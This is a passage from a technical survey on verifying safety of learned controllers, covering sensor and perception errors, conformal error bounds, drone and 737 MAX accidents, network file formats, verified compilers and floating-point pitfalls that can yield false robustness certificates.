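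Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modeled one. The main difference was that the real corridor had some reflective surfaces. When such a surface deflects a ray, the lidar receives nothing back and reports no obstacle in that direction, so the network's input shows open space where there is a wall. They tested each network in ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and later in ten more with the surfaces uncovered. The totals below are sums of the published results for each network.

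| Networks with 21 rays | Runs without hitting a wall, surfaces covered | Runs without hitting a wall, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified networks | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| – four of them trained with DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| – six of them trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Two networks that could not be verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

If both models had been exact, no verified network would have hit a wall in any run. The proof required more than avoiding collisions, so some of the successful runs may still have come within 0.3 metres of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in both settings to lidar faults, since covering the surfaces did not remove every reflection. The proof covered the closed loop, but it assumed that each ray measures the distance to the nearest wall, and this assumption failed. It was fairly accurate for rays that did return.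 With the car standing still, more than 90% of them were within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when no reflections occur. Their results support the claim that the model describes the covered corridor well. They don't show that verification distinguished safe networks from unsafe ones, because the two unverified networks crashed only once in 20 runs in that corridor.

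The difficulty of each proof may have been more informative. Seven of the networks could be verified using pieces 0.5 cm wide, while the other three needed pieces of 0.2 cm. With the surfaces uncovered, the first seven avoided the walls in 52 of 70 runs, and the other three avoided them in 12 of 30. Ivanov and colleagues think that needing narrow pieces is a sign that a network overreacts to small changes in its input, which would also make it vulnerable to bad readings. Ten networks are too few to establish this, particularly as the three difficult ones all came from the same training algorithm.

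To check whether missing rays explained the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues tested four of the verified networks in simulation, deleting five rays at random when the car was near the turn.

| Network | Safe simulated runs with missing rays | Safe real runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, first network | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, second network | 51% | 4 of 10 |
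| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, first network | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, first network | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Simulating the faults separated the fragile networks from the robust ones much as testing in the real corridor did. Simulation could therefore have revealed the problem beforehand, but only if someone had thought to simulate this particular fault. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network to withstand it. During training they had varied the starting conditions and added noise to the measurements, both standard precautions, but a missing ray can change a reading far more than ordinary noise does.

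### From scene geometry to bounds on an image

The racing-car proof contains an explicit sensor model, a formula that gives every reading for every state. Such models are much harder to build for cameras, because a small movement changes thousands of pixels at once. Network verifiers usually allow each pixel to vary independently by a small amount, which describes movement poorly. A bound loose enough to include the picture from a slightly tilted camera would also include a vast number of pictures that no camera could take.

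Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, derive the possible images from the scene instead. One of their examples is Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms. Suppose the first arm's angle is between 45° and 50° and the second's between 10° and 13°. The method then works as follows:

1. It treats each arm as a cut-out picture with a mask that marks which pixels the arm covers. A change in angle rotates the cut-out, and the second arm also moves with the end of the first.
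2. For every pixel of every cut-out, it computes two linear functions of the angles that enclose the pixel's possible values.
3. It layers the cut-outs over the background. Where an arm covers a fraction α of a pixel, the colour is α times the arm's colour plus (1 − α) times whatever lies behind it. This gives bounds on the complete image.
4. It passes these bounds through the policy's network to get a range of actions, and through the equations of motion to get a range of next states. It then starts again from those states.

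The result is a true reachable set for a policy whose only input is pixels. Estornell and colleagues computed such sets several steps ahead for three simple control problems, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding one Acrobot image of that size took 26 seconds. An earlier method, NNLander-VeriF, also encoded a camera formally and handled black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues wrote in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that they knew of no such study with larger images.

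These proofs assume that the scene consists of the listed objects and that each looks exactly as the model renders it. This holds by construction in a computer-generated test problem, but a shadow or a wet patch on a real road would violate it. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would need further guarantees about the differences between simulation and reality. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes bounds derived from geometry as working well for runways and lanes but poorly in unstructured surroundings.

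Some researchers replace the camera with a neural network trained to generate the image for each state. A proof then covers every image this network can generate, and anyone relying on it must trust that the real camera produces no others. Few studies work with camera images directly, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026).

### How much error the loop can tolerate

Another approach leaves the image out of the proof and describes only the errors in what perception reports. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract as a rule M that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

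- Conformance: in every state of the invariant, and in every environment under consideration, the estimate that perception actually produces is in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state of the invariant, whichever estimate in M(x) the policy receives, the next state is in the invariant again.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the machine starts inside the invariant, it stays there. A verifier can prove correctness because it involves only the contract, the policy and the plant model, but people can only test conformance because it depends on physical factors such as lenses and weather.

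An obvious contract for the corridor robot, that the reading is always within 3 cm of the true distance, is stricter than safety requires. The robot cannot drive further than 5.5 cm before its next decision, so at a true distance of 5.5 cm or more it is safe for the coming round whatever the laser reads. At 2.5 cm, the reading has to stay below the 8.5 cm threshold, so an error of almost 6 cm is tolerable. The permitted error shrinks to 3 cm only when the true distance is just below 5.5 cm.

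Hsieh and colleagues compute tolerances of this kind automatically. Their main example is a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 metres wide. A published network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further software estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into as many as 160 cells and did the following for each:

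1. They fitted a linear function that predicts the estimate from the true values. This captures systematic errors, for example a tendency to place the car too far left.
2. An optimisation program searched for the estimate closest to this prediction that would make the policy break the invariant.
3. They permitted every estimate closer than that one. The permitted set is therefore about as large as safety allows.
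4. They measured how often LaneNet's actual estimates fell inside the permitted set, using at least 300 simulated images per cell. They call this share the precision.

Finally, they inserted the permitted sets into the C code of the controller and the car model, and the model checker CBMC confirmed that the invariant holds. The proof applies to a car whose perception always stays within the permitted sets. The precision measures how closely the real perception software matches this assumption.

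With the finest division, precision was above 90% in several cells but close to zero near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. The cause was the invariant, which required the car's deviation from the ideal course never to increase. When the deviation is almost zero, nearly any error in perception increases it. Hsieh and colleagues then tried a looser invariant, which only required the deviation to stay below a fixed limit. Precision then remained low only in states that really are dangerous. A proof can therefore fail because its invariant is too strict, even though the car would have stayed in its lane.

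A precision of 90% also gives limited assurance over time. A car that makes ten decisions per second makes 30 in three seconds. If each estimate had an independent 90% chance of being inside the permitted set, all 30 would be inside in about 4% of cases. The proof no longer applies once a single estimate falls outside the set, although the car may recover at the next step and avoid an accident. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe. Their images came from three types of simulated road in two kinds of light, and nobody knows how often a real car would meet comparable conditions. Precision rose when they tested on only one of the three road types, which suggests that narrower operating conditions make such a contract easier to satisfy.

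Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. They find all the states that could have produced the current estimate, and the policy acts as if the most dangerous of them were true. If the corridor robot's laser reads 5.5 cm and can be off by up to 3 cm, the true distance is between 2.5 and 8.5 cm, and the robot acts on 2.5 cm.

Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cars that used cameras and learned perception to follow another vehicle in various kinds of weather. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction made 33 of them safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the contract did not conform. They had learned the set of possible states from data, and the true state may have been outside that set in those scenarios.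 The correction can protect a car only from perception errors no larger than the contract allows for.

### Error bounds from recorded runs

A contract needs numerical bounds on the perception error, and a statistical method called conformal prediction can supply them without a model of the sensor. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 runs, then make one more run under the same conditions. Each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, the second largest, and so on, so the new run has at most a 5% chance of being among the five worst. Its largest error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. This argument works for any perception software and any distribution of errors. It requires only that the runs be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, so nothing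 distinguishes the new run from the recorded ones in advance.

A proof about the closed loop needs the bound to hold at every step of a run. The simplest solution computes a separate bound for each step and divides the permitted 5% among them, but this is wasteful. In a 90-step run, each step gets 0.056%, and the method needs at least 1,799 recorded runs to give any finite bound.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the states into regions and takes each recorded run's largest error in each region. This suits perception, whose errors tend to depend on where the machine is. A lidar, for instance, may be reliable in a straight corridor and poor near a corner. The permitted 5% is divided among the regions, and an optimisation program chooses both the regions and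 their shares. Verisig then computes reachable sets, allowing the estimate to be wrong by up to the bound for each region.

One of Geng and colleagues' two examples is again a one-tenth-scale racing car, this time only in simulation. A network estimates the car's position and heading relative to a planned path from 21 lidar rays, a filter smooths the estimates, and a simple rule steers the car fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues used 2,000 simulated runs to obtain error bounds for nine regions. Verisig took 212 hours to verify that, if the errors stay within those bounds, the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. In 2,000 further simulated runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time, against a target of 95%.

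Like the plant models fitted to recorded runs, this guarantee leaves up to one run in twenty uncovered and may no longer hold after the policy is retrained. It also assumes that the equations of motion are correct.

Above all, conditions in deployment have to resemble those in the recordings. In their other example, in which a car has to climb a hill, Geng and colleagues blurred the camera images to imitate poor conditions. The network had never trained on blurred images, yet the guarantee held up well, with about 95% of test runs inside the bounds. However, the recordings used to compute the bounds had the same kind of blur as the test runs. The example therefore shows that conformal bounds can hold for a badly trained network, but not that they still hold when conditions change after the recordings end.

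For example, error bounds from runs with the corridor's reflective surfaces covered would carry no guarantee once somebody removed the covers. Bounds from runs with the surfaces uncovered would be valid but probably much larger, and the proof might fail. Failure would be the correct result, because the car hits the wall in a third of its runs.

### Rain on a lidar and a faulty vane

In two accidents, investigators found that software had acted on a wrong reading and that no check had caught the error. Neither case involved a formal proof of the control loop or, as far as the investigators' accounts show, a learned controller.

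In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in rainy weather at a test site in Oregon. According to US National Transportation Safety Board records, false lidar readings of altitude caused the crashes. The software registered the drones as landed and cut power to their motors while they were still in the air. A proof could easily have shown that the software follows the rule of switching off the motors after landing, but the assumption that a reading of zero altitude means the drone is on the ground failed. The company's previous model also had switches on its underside that could confirm contact with the ground, and rain on a lidar would not have triggered them.

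In a more recent accident, in November 2026, an Amazon drone struck power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that two federal agencies were investigating, so it is too early to say whether perception was at fault.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one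 sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. In their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors.

MCAS responded to its input as its designers intended. A proof that assumed the angle-of-attack reading was correct would have been valid but would not have revealed the danger. If the engineers had allowed for a 20-degree error in the reading, the proof would most likely have failed, and they would have had to explain why such an error could not occur or change the design.

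Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong but not which one, so this remedy suits functions that the aircraft can do without. MCAS no longer depends on one sensor being right, but it still depends on the weaker assumption that the two are not wrong by similar amounts at the same time. A faulty part in one sensor is unlikely to violate this assumption, but ice that blocks both vanes might.

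## The policy language and its translation to machine code

Even with an exact distance reading, the corridor robot is safe only if its computer applies the test used in the proof. The proof is about a formula, but the robot runs machine code. A programming language or network file, a runtime and a compiler usually lie between the two, and any of them can change what the policy does.

### Turning networks into trees and programs

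A verifier can check a decision tree branch by branch, but good trees are hard to train directly. Researchers therefore often train a neural network, then train a tree or a short program to imitate it, a process called distillation.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for distilling a neural network into a decision tree. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, records the states it reaches, labels each state with the action the network would take, and trains a new tree on all the states recorded so far. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight. For Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score. An earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

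Bastani and colleagues also distilled a 31-node tree for a simpler game, in which a paddle must stop a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the ball's motion both consist of linear pieces, so the property becomes a combination of linear inequalities, which the automatic solver Z3 can decide.

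The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried adding one node to the tree and, separately, making the paddle longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but they had no way of knowing whether it failed in other cases.

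Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network into programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their DSL has arithmetic, "if … then … else", and two operations on past sensor readings: "peek" returns a single reading and "fold" combines several, for example by adding them up. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then calculates

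3.97 × (target − latest reading) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five differences from the target) + 48.79 × (previous reading − latest reading).

Verma and colleagues proved that the result stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all permitted readings, and that it changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has been almost constant. Neither property implies that the car stays on the track. The programs were slower than the network (62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track), but they completed four tracks they had not been trained on, while the network crashed on all four.

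A proof about a distilled program does not carry over to the network it imitates, as *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. That framework leaves the network in control but switches to the verified program whenever the network's action would take the system outside the program's invariant.

Distillation also does not guarantee a policy that people can understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person cannot work through a deep tree by hand, even though a computer can always list the rules behind each action.

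### Two rules with three meanings

The same policy text can have three meanings:

- The verifier gives it a mathematical meaning, often in terms of real numbers.
- An interpreter or runtime, the software that executes the policy during training and testing, gives it a second meaning.
- The compiled binary on the machine gives it a third.

The proof applies to the machine only if the meaning the verifier assigns to the policy matches what the binary does, and tests run in the interpreter are evidence about the machine only if the interpreter matches the binary too.

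In the acceleration program, for example, "previous reading − latest reading" is negative when the engine speeds up, which reduces the acceleration. If the engine speed rises from 0.40 to 0.41, this term contributes −0.49. A runtime that stored the readings in the opposite order would make the term +0.49 and speed the engine up further. The formula also doesn't divide by the time between readings. If the runtime called the program twice as often, the difference between readings, and therefore the term's effect, would be about half as large.

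A policy for the corridor robot can consist of just two rules:

1. If d < 5.5, set v to 0.
2. If d ≥ 0, set v to 25.

In the proof, d is a real number in centimetres, v is in centimetres per second, and only the first matching rule applies. The robot therefore stops below 5.5 cm and drives otherwise. The following errors would leave the proof valid but could still send the robot into the wall:

- Both rules match when d is below 5.5. If the runtime carries out every matching rule in order, rule 2 overwrites the 0 with 25, and the robot never stops.
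- If the sensor software supplies millimetres, a distance of 3.5 cm arrives as 35 and the robot drives on. If it supplies metres, the robot never moves, because 0.75 is less than 5.5.
- Suppose the specification forbids even touching the wall. Rule 1 then needs d ≤ 5.5, and a translator that writes < instead makes the robot drive at exactly 5.5 cm. A real number is almost never exactly 5.5, but a sensor that reports whole millimetres produces such ties regularly. The robot covers 55 mm in each full round, so one starting distance in 55 leads to a reading of exactly 55 mm. Starting 77 cm from the wall is one example.
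- Suppose the program calculates the threshold by multiplying 220 milliseconds by 250 millimetres per second. The product, 55,000, is too large for a signed 16-bit integer. It typically wraps round to −10,536, and dividing by 1,000 gives a threshold of about −10 mm. No distance is below that, so the robot never stops.
- Suppose rule 1 stops the robot when d/v, the time left before it reaches the wall, is below 0.22 seconds. Once the robot has stopped 3.5 cm from the wall, v is 0. Some proof assistants, including Lean, define division by zero as 0, so in the proof the robot stays where it is. In floating-point arithmetic, 3.5/0 is infinity. Rule 1 no longer applies, and the robot sets off again and hits the wall 0.14 seconds later.
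- If the laser misses an update, the variable d may still hold the value from the previous round. At 3.5 cm the program would then use 9 cm and drive on.

This policy is small enough to check completely. A 16-bit reading has only 65,536 possible values, so engineers can run the binary on every one, at both speeds, and compare each answer with the verifier's formula. This would reveal the errors in rule order, comparison, overflow and division, but not the wrong units or the old reading, which arise before the policy receives its input. Five 16-bit inputs have too many combinations to try, unless a preprocessing step rounds the inputs first, as in Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu. That analysis ran the networks themselves, so it did not depend on a separate description of what they compute.

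A well-designed DSL can also rule out some of these errors. The type system of Verma and colleagues' language rejects a program that reads further back than the recorded history. A type system can similarly reject a program that mixes centimetres and millimetres, if the language treats them as different types.

### What a network file and a property file mean

Most neural network verifiers read two files. An ONNX file describes the network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. A VNN-LIB file describes the property to be verified as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.

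The constraints describe a counterexample, so the property holds if no input satisfies them. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that people have to negate the property by hand. To prove that a network stops the corridor robot below 5.5 cm, the file must specify d < 5.5 and v > 0. If somebody forgets the negation and writes d < 5.5 and v = 0, the verifier reports the property as proved for a network that always drives at full speed, because no input satisfies those constraints.

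Long files make such mistakes harder to notice. A robustness property, which requires that small changes to an image have little effect on the output, can be written in one line of mathematics. Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that the VNN-LIB version for a ten-class image classifier takes a couple of thousand lines.

VNN-LIB 1.0 was also ambiguous. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team had to write its own parser, and the tools accepted subtly different inputs. A property file that worked with one verifier could therefore fail with another. Rejecting a file does not compromise soundness, but a tool that parses it differently may prove a different property from the one intended.

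In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the VNN-LIB format with a formal grammar, a type system and a formal semantics, which exactly defines the mathematical problem each file specifies. They wrote these definitions in Agda, a proof assistant, to check their consistency. Each file now declares the numeric type of every input and output. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers although it runs in floating-point arithmetic. The new version allows this only if the file uses a special type called "real", which signals that the file's author accepts that the result may be unsound.

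At the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The tools could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not recognize.

The new VNN-LIB semantics still depends on what the network file means, but the file's format, ONNX, has no formal semantics. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence, and that other entries referred readers to software libraries. A working group has been preparing a precise definition of part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list what such a definition must supply and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so that a precise definition of ONNX can be added later without changing VNN-LIB.

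Type checking also misses some mistakes. VNN-LIB 2.0 matches the inputs declared in a property file to those in the network file by order, not by name. If a network takes a distance and a speed, both single 32-bit numbers, and a new export swaps them, the types still match, and the verifier would apply the distance limit to the speed. Matching by order does save people from rewriting their properties whenever an export renames an input.

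When tools disagree at the competition, the organisers run the claimed counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. This makes the decision reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may give different results in other software. No comparable test exists for a claim that a property holds. Such a claim counts as wrong only if somebody finds a valid counterexample.

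### From the trained network to the verified file

Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and then convert it to ONNX. The verifier proves a property of the ONNX file. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, most publications rely on the unstated assumption that the original network has the same property. They call this problem the implementation gap and describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified.

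One common way to convert a network is to run it on an example input and record the operations it performs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) warns that the recording can miss branches in the program. Suppose the corridor policy uses an "if" statement to choose between driving and stopping, and the example input is a distance of 3 cm. The recording contains only the branch that stops the robot. A verifier would correctly prove that the exported policy never hits the wall, but if the robot runs the original program, the proof does not cover the driving branch, which could use any threshold.

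The code around the network adds what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. People state requirements in centimetres or as yes-or-no conditions, but a network often receives rescaled numbers. If the corridor network expects distances divided by 100, the verifier has to check inputs below 0.055. The proof then applies to the robot only if the running program divides by 100 as well. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument into three steps:

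1. The network satisfies a condition on its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network that satisfies this condition meets the requirement in its original units, once the code that converts the inputs and outputs is added.
3. Any component that meets that requirement makes the whole program safe.

A network verifier establishes only the first step. Vehicle, a specification language, lets people include the conversion in the specification and then automatically generates the query for the verifier. It can also pass the result to Agda for a proof about the larger program.

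After export, some runtimes change the network again by merging neighbouring layers or choosing between several algorithms for the same operation. These changes can affect rounding and the order of operations.

### Giving networks a meaning in a proof assistant

Researchers have formalised networks in several proof assistants, including Isabelle and Rocq. George and colleagues' TorchLean goes further by letting users define, train, run and verify a network within Lean. It represents the network as a single graph of exactly defined operations, so proofs and executions refer to the same graph. Each array's type includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions.

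TorchLean can use an outside verifier without trusting it, because Lean checks the verifier's bounds against the graph before any result based on them becomes a TorchLean theorem. On 30 benchmark properties of networks that recognise handwritten digits, TorchLean's built-in methods proved at most 6, while an outside tool produced bounds strong enough to prove 13.

Running everything under the formal definition is slow. George and colleagues timed one step in the training of a neural controller, the search for states that violate a stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds with Lean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

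For speed, TorchLean can run networks on a graphics processor using unverified code. George and colleagues state that this code is not part of the proof. They assume separately that it computes the function defined in Lean, and they can test this assumption but have not proved it. The trusted base is therefore smaller and easier to see than in the usual chain of tools, but it still includes the fast code that most people would want to use.

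### A compiler with a proof

Trees and short programs avoid most of these problems because developers can write them in an ordinary language such as C, which a compiler translates into machine code.

Compilers contain errors too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared their outputs. When the outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

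One of those compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that if it compiles a program successfully and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the C code prescribes. Yang and colleagues found errors in CompCert's unverified parts. After its developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on random testing produced no further case of wrong code. Such testing cannot show that none remain, but it kept finding errors in the optimising stages of the other compilers.

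CompCert's theorem covers only the translation, so a policy that confuses centimetres with millimetres would still confuse them in machine code. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a policy with undefined behaviour, such as one that stores five past readings in an array and then reads a sixth.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where CompCert and two variants of it could still go wrong. Its examples include errors that have since been corrected.

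| Where the error was | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the C program, before the verified part begins | When two variables had the same name, the compiler used the size of the wrong one | An array had 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Writing out assembly code | The operands of an instruction that calculates a × b + c were in the wrong order | Wrong code without a warning |
| Writing out assembly code, in a variant called CompCert-KVX | "nand" came out as "and" | Wrong code without a warning |
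| Expanding a memory-copy command into instructions | A test of whether two registers were the same was wrong | Wrong code without a warning on four types of processor |
| Expanding the same command on another occasion | An address offset was invalid | The assembler rejected the code |

Monniaux and Boulmé found that none of the known problems in CompCert were in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which turns the compiler's internal representation into text for the assembler. The instructions involved are rare, so ordinary use had not revealed the errors. Random test programs exposed the "nand" error. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic tests of every instruction and of the compiler's assumptions about the processor. They consider this more urgent than removing the proof assistant's theoretical weaknesses, which had not caused any known error in CompCert.

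Some errors in the trusted part were harmless only by luck. CompCert's description of certain instructions left out registers that they overwrite. This seems not to have produced wrong code, because the compiler never kept lasting values in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct, and still got wrong code.

CompCert's output also has to pass through an assembler and linker, which the proof does not cover. CakeML, another verified compiler, generates machine code directly.

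### Checking each translation

Engineers can use translation validation to check each compiled program instead of proving that the compiler is always right. An ordinary compiler translates the program, and a separate tool then tries to prove that the output behaves like the source. If the compiler makes a mistake, the proof attempt should fail. It can also fail on correct code that the tool cannot analyze, so a failure by itself isn't evidence of a compiler bug.

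Suppose the source of the two-rule policy contains the test d < 55, with d in whole millimetres, and the compiler turns it into d ≤ 54. A tool that checks the compiler's output can prove that the two tests are equivalent for every integer reading. They are not equivalent for real numbers, because 54.5 passes only the first. If the verifier treated d as a real number, the check of the compiler would still succeed, but the verifier's policy and the compiled one would be different functions. They would agree on every whole-millimetre reading, but this would need a separate proof.

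The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, use translation validation with gcc, a standard C compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé quote the project's leader, Gernot Heiser, as saying that the project did not choose CompCert because its proof and the kernel's use different logics, and he could not be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. If the assumptions differ, the two proofs cannot be combined into one that covers the machine code, even if each is correct.

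Verified compilers and translation validation can also complement each other. CompCert lets unverified code choose which registers to use and may then check the choice. For some processors, a commercial tool called Valex checks the work of the assembler and linker by comparing CompCert's output with the final binary.

The choice between a verified compiler and translation validation depends partly on how often the learned policy changes. A verified compiler needs no new proof when developers retrain a decision tree, as long as the new code has no undefined behaviour. Translation validation has to run again for each version, but it works with the compiler the developers already use. In both cases, they also have to verify the new policy.

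Something similar is possible for networks. A VNN-LIB 2.0 file can refer to two networks, and Roy and colleagues mention comparing a network with a version that uses less precise numbers. A verifier could try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a stated amount on a given set of inputs. The proof would cover only the two ONNX files, so the software that runs the chosen file would still have to be trusted.

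## Computer arithmetic

Proofs about learned controllers usually treat distances, speeds and network weights as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Even if the compiler correctly preserves the operations in a policy, the processor carries them out on numbers with a limited number of digits. A single rounding error is normally far smaller than the error of any sensor, but rounding can still change what a machine does if a decision is close to a threshold, errors add up over many hours, or the program subtracts two large numbers that are almost equal.

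### Fixed point and floating point

A fixed-point number is a whole number with an agreed scale. If the corridor robot's software stores distances in units of 1/256 cm, the integer 1,408 means 5.5 cm. The steps are the same size everywhere, so rounding down loses less than one step. But the range is short. In these units, a signed 16-bit integer reaches just under 128 cm. Embedded systems often use fixed point because whole-number arithmetic is fast and needs only simple hardware.

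A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point, as in 6.02 × 10²³, except that the digits are binary. Float32 keeps 24 binary digits, and float64 keeps 53. The processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number that the format can represent. In float32 this normally changes the result by at most 6 parts in 100 million. The gap between neighbouring float32 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.0000001 just above 1 to 0.0625 near a million.

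Binary formats cannot hold 0.1 exactly, because its binary digits go on forever, like the decimal digits of 1/3. In float64, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so if a policy tests whether 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3, the test returns false.

The order of additions also affects the result. In float64, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 binary digits and the processor rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A neuron in a network may add up hundreds of products, and the fastest order depends on the hardware, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on a graphics processor and an ordinary processor.

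Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding occurs in two places. The network rounds when it runs, so its outputs differ from those of the exact-arithmetic network in the proof. The verifier may also round in its own calculations, which can let it accept a false claim even if its code has no bugs.

### The first false certificates

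Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which score each class and pick the one with the highest score. A classifier is robust at an image if no change to the image up to a stated size makes it pick another class. A verifier's report that the classifier is robust at an image is a false certificate if the running network picks another class after a change within that size.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to search for such cases systematically. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which means that in principle it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. It therefore also certifies images whose nearest counterexample is only just outside the permitted range, where a tiny error can decide the outcome. Their search had three steps:

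1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Darkening it by less than another ten-millionth made the certificate fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to picking another class.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of the result, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors tipped the network into another class.

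The experiment used 32 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and five ways of calculating the network's convolutions. False certificates occurred in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of them with Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors. The search targeted images at the very edge of robustness, so this share does not show how often false certificates occur in ordinary use.

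CROWN, a verifier that computes conservative bounds instead of exact answers, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Conservative bounds don't guarantee a correct certification either. Jia and Rinard built a network whose output depends on a threshold of 10⁻⁷, and CROWN certified it even though rounding errors could push the network over that threshold.

They also warn against relying on a small safety margin, such as verifying a network for input changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Nobody has shown that such a margin is large enough, and the network's designer can make the rounding error much larger.

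Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed networks of that kind in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). One neuron in their network can compute ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. The running network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. If a program adds the 1 before it subtracts ω, the 1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0. MIPVerify passes its problem to a separate solver, whose order of operations is hard to control. Zombori and colleagues tested 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω and three different solvers. In every case, errors in the verifier's arithmetic led MIPVerify to report wrongly that no permitted input changes the class.

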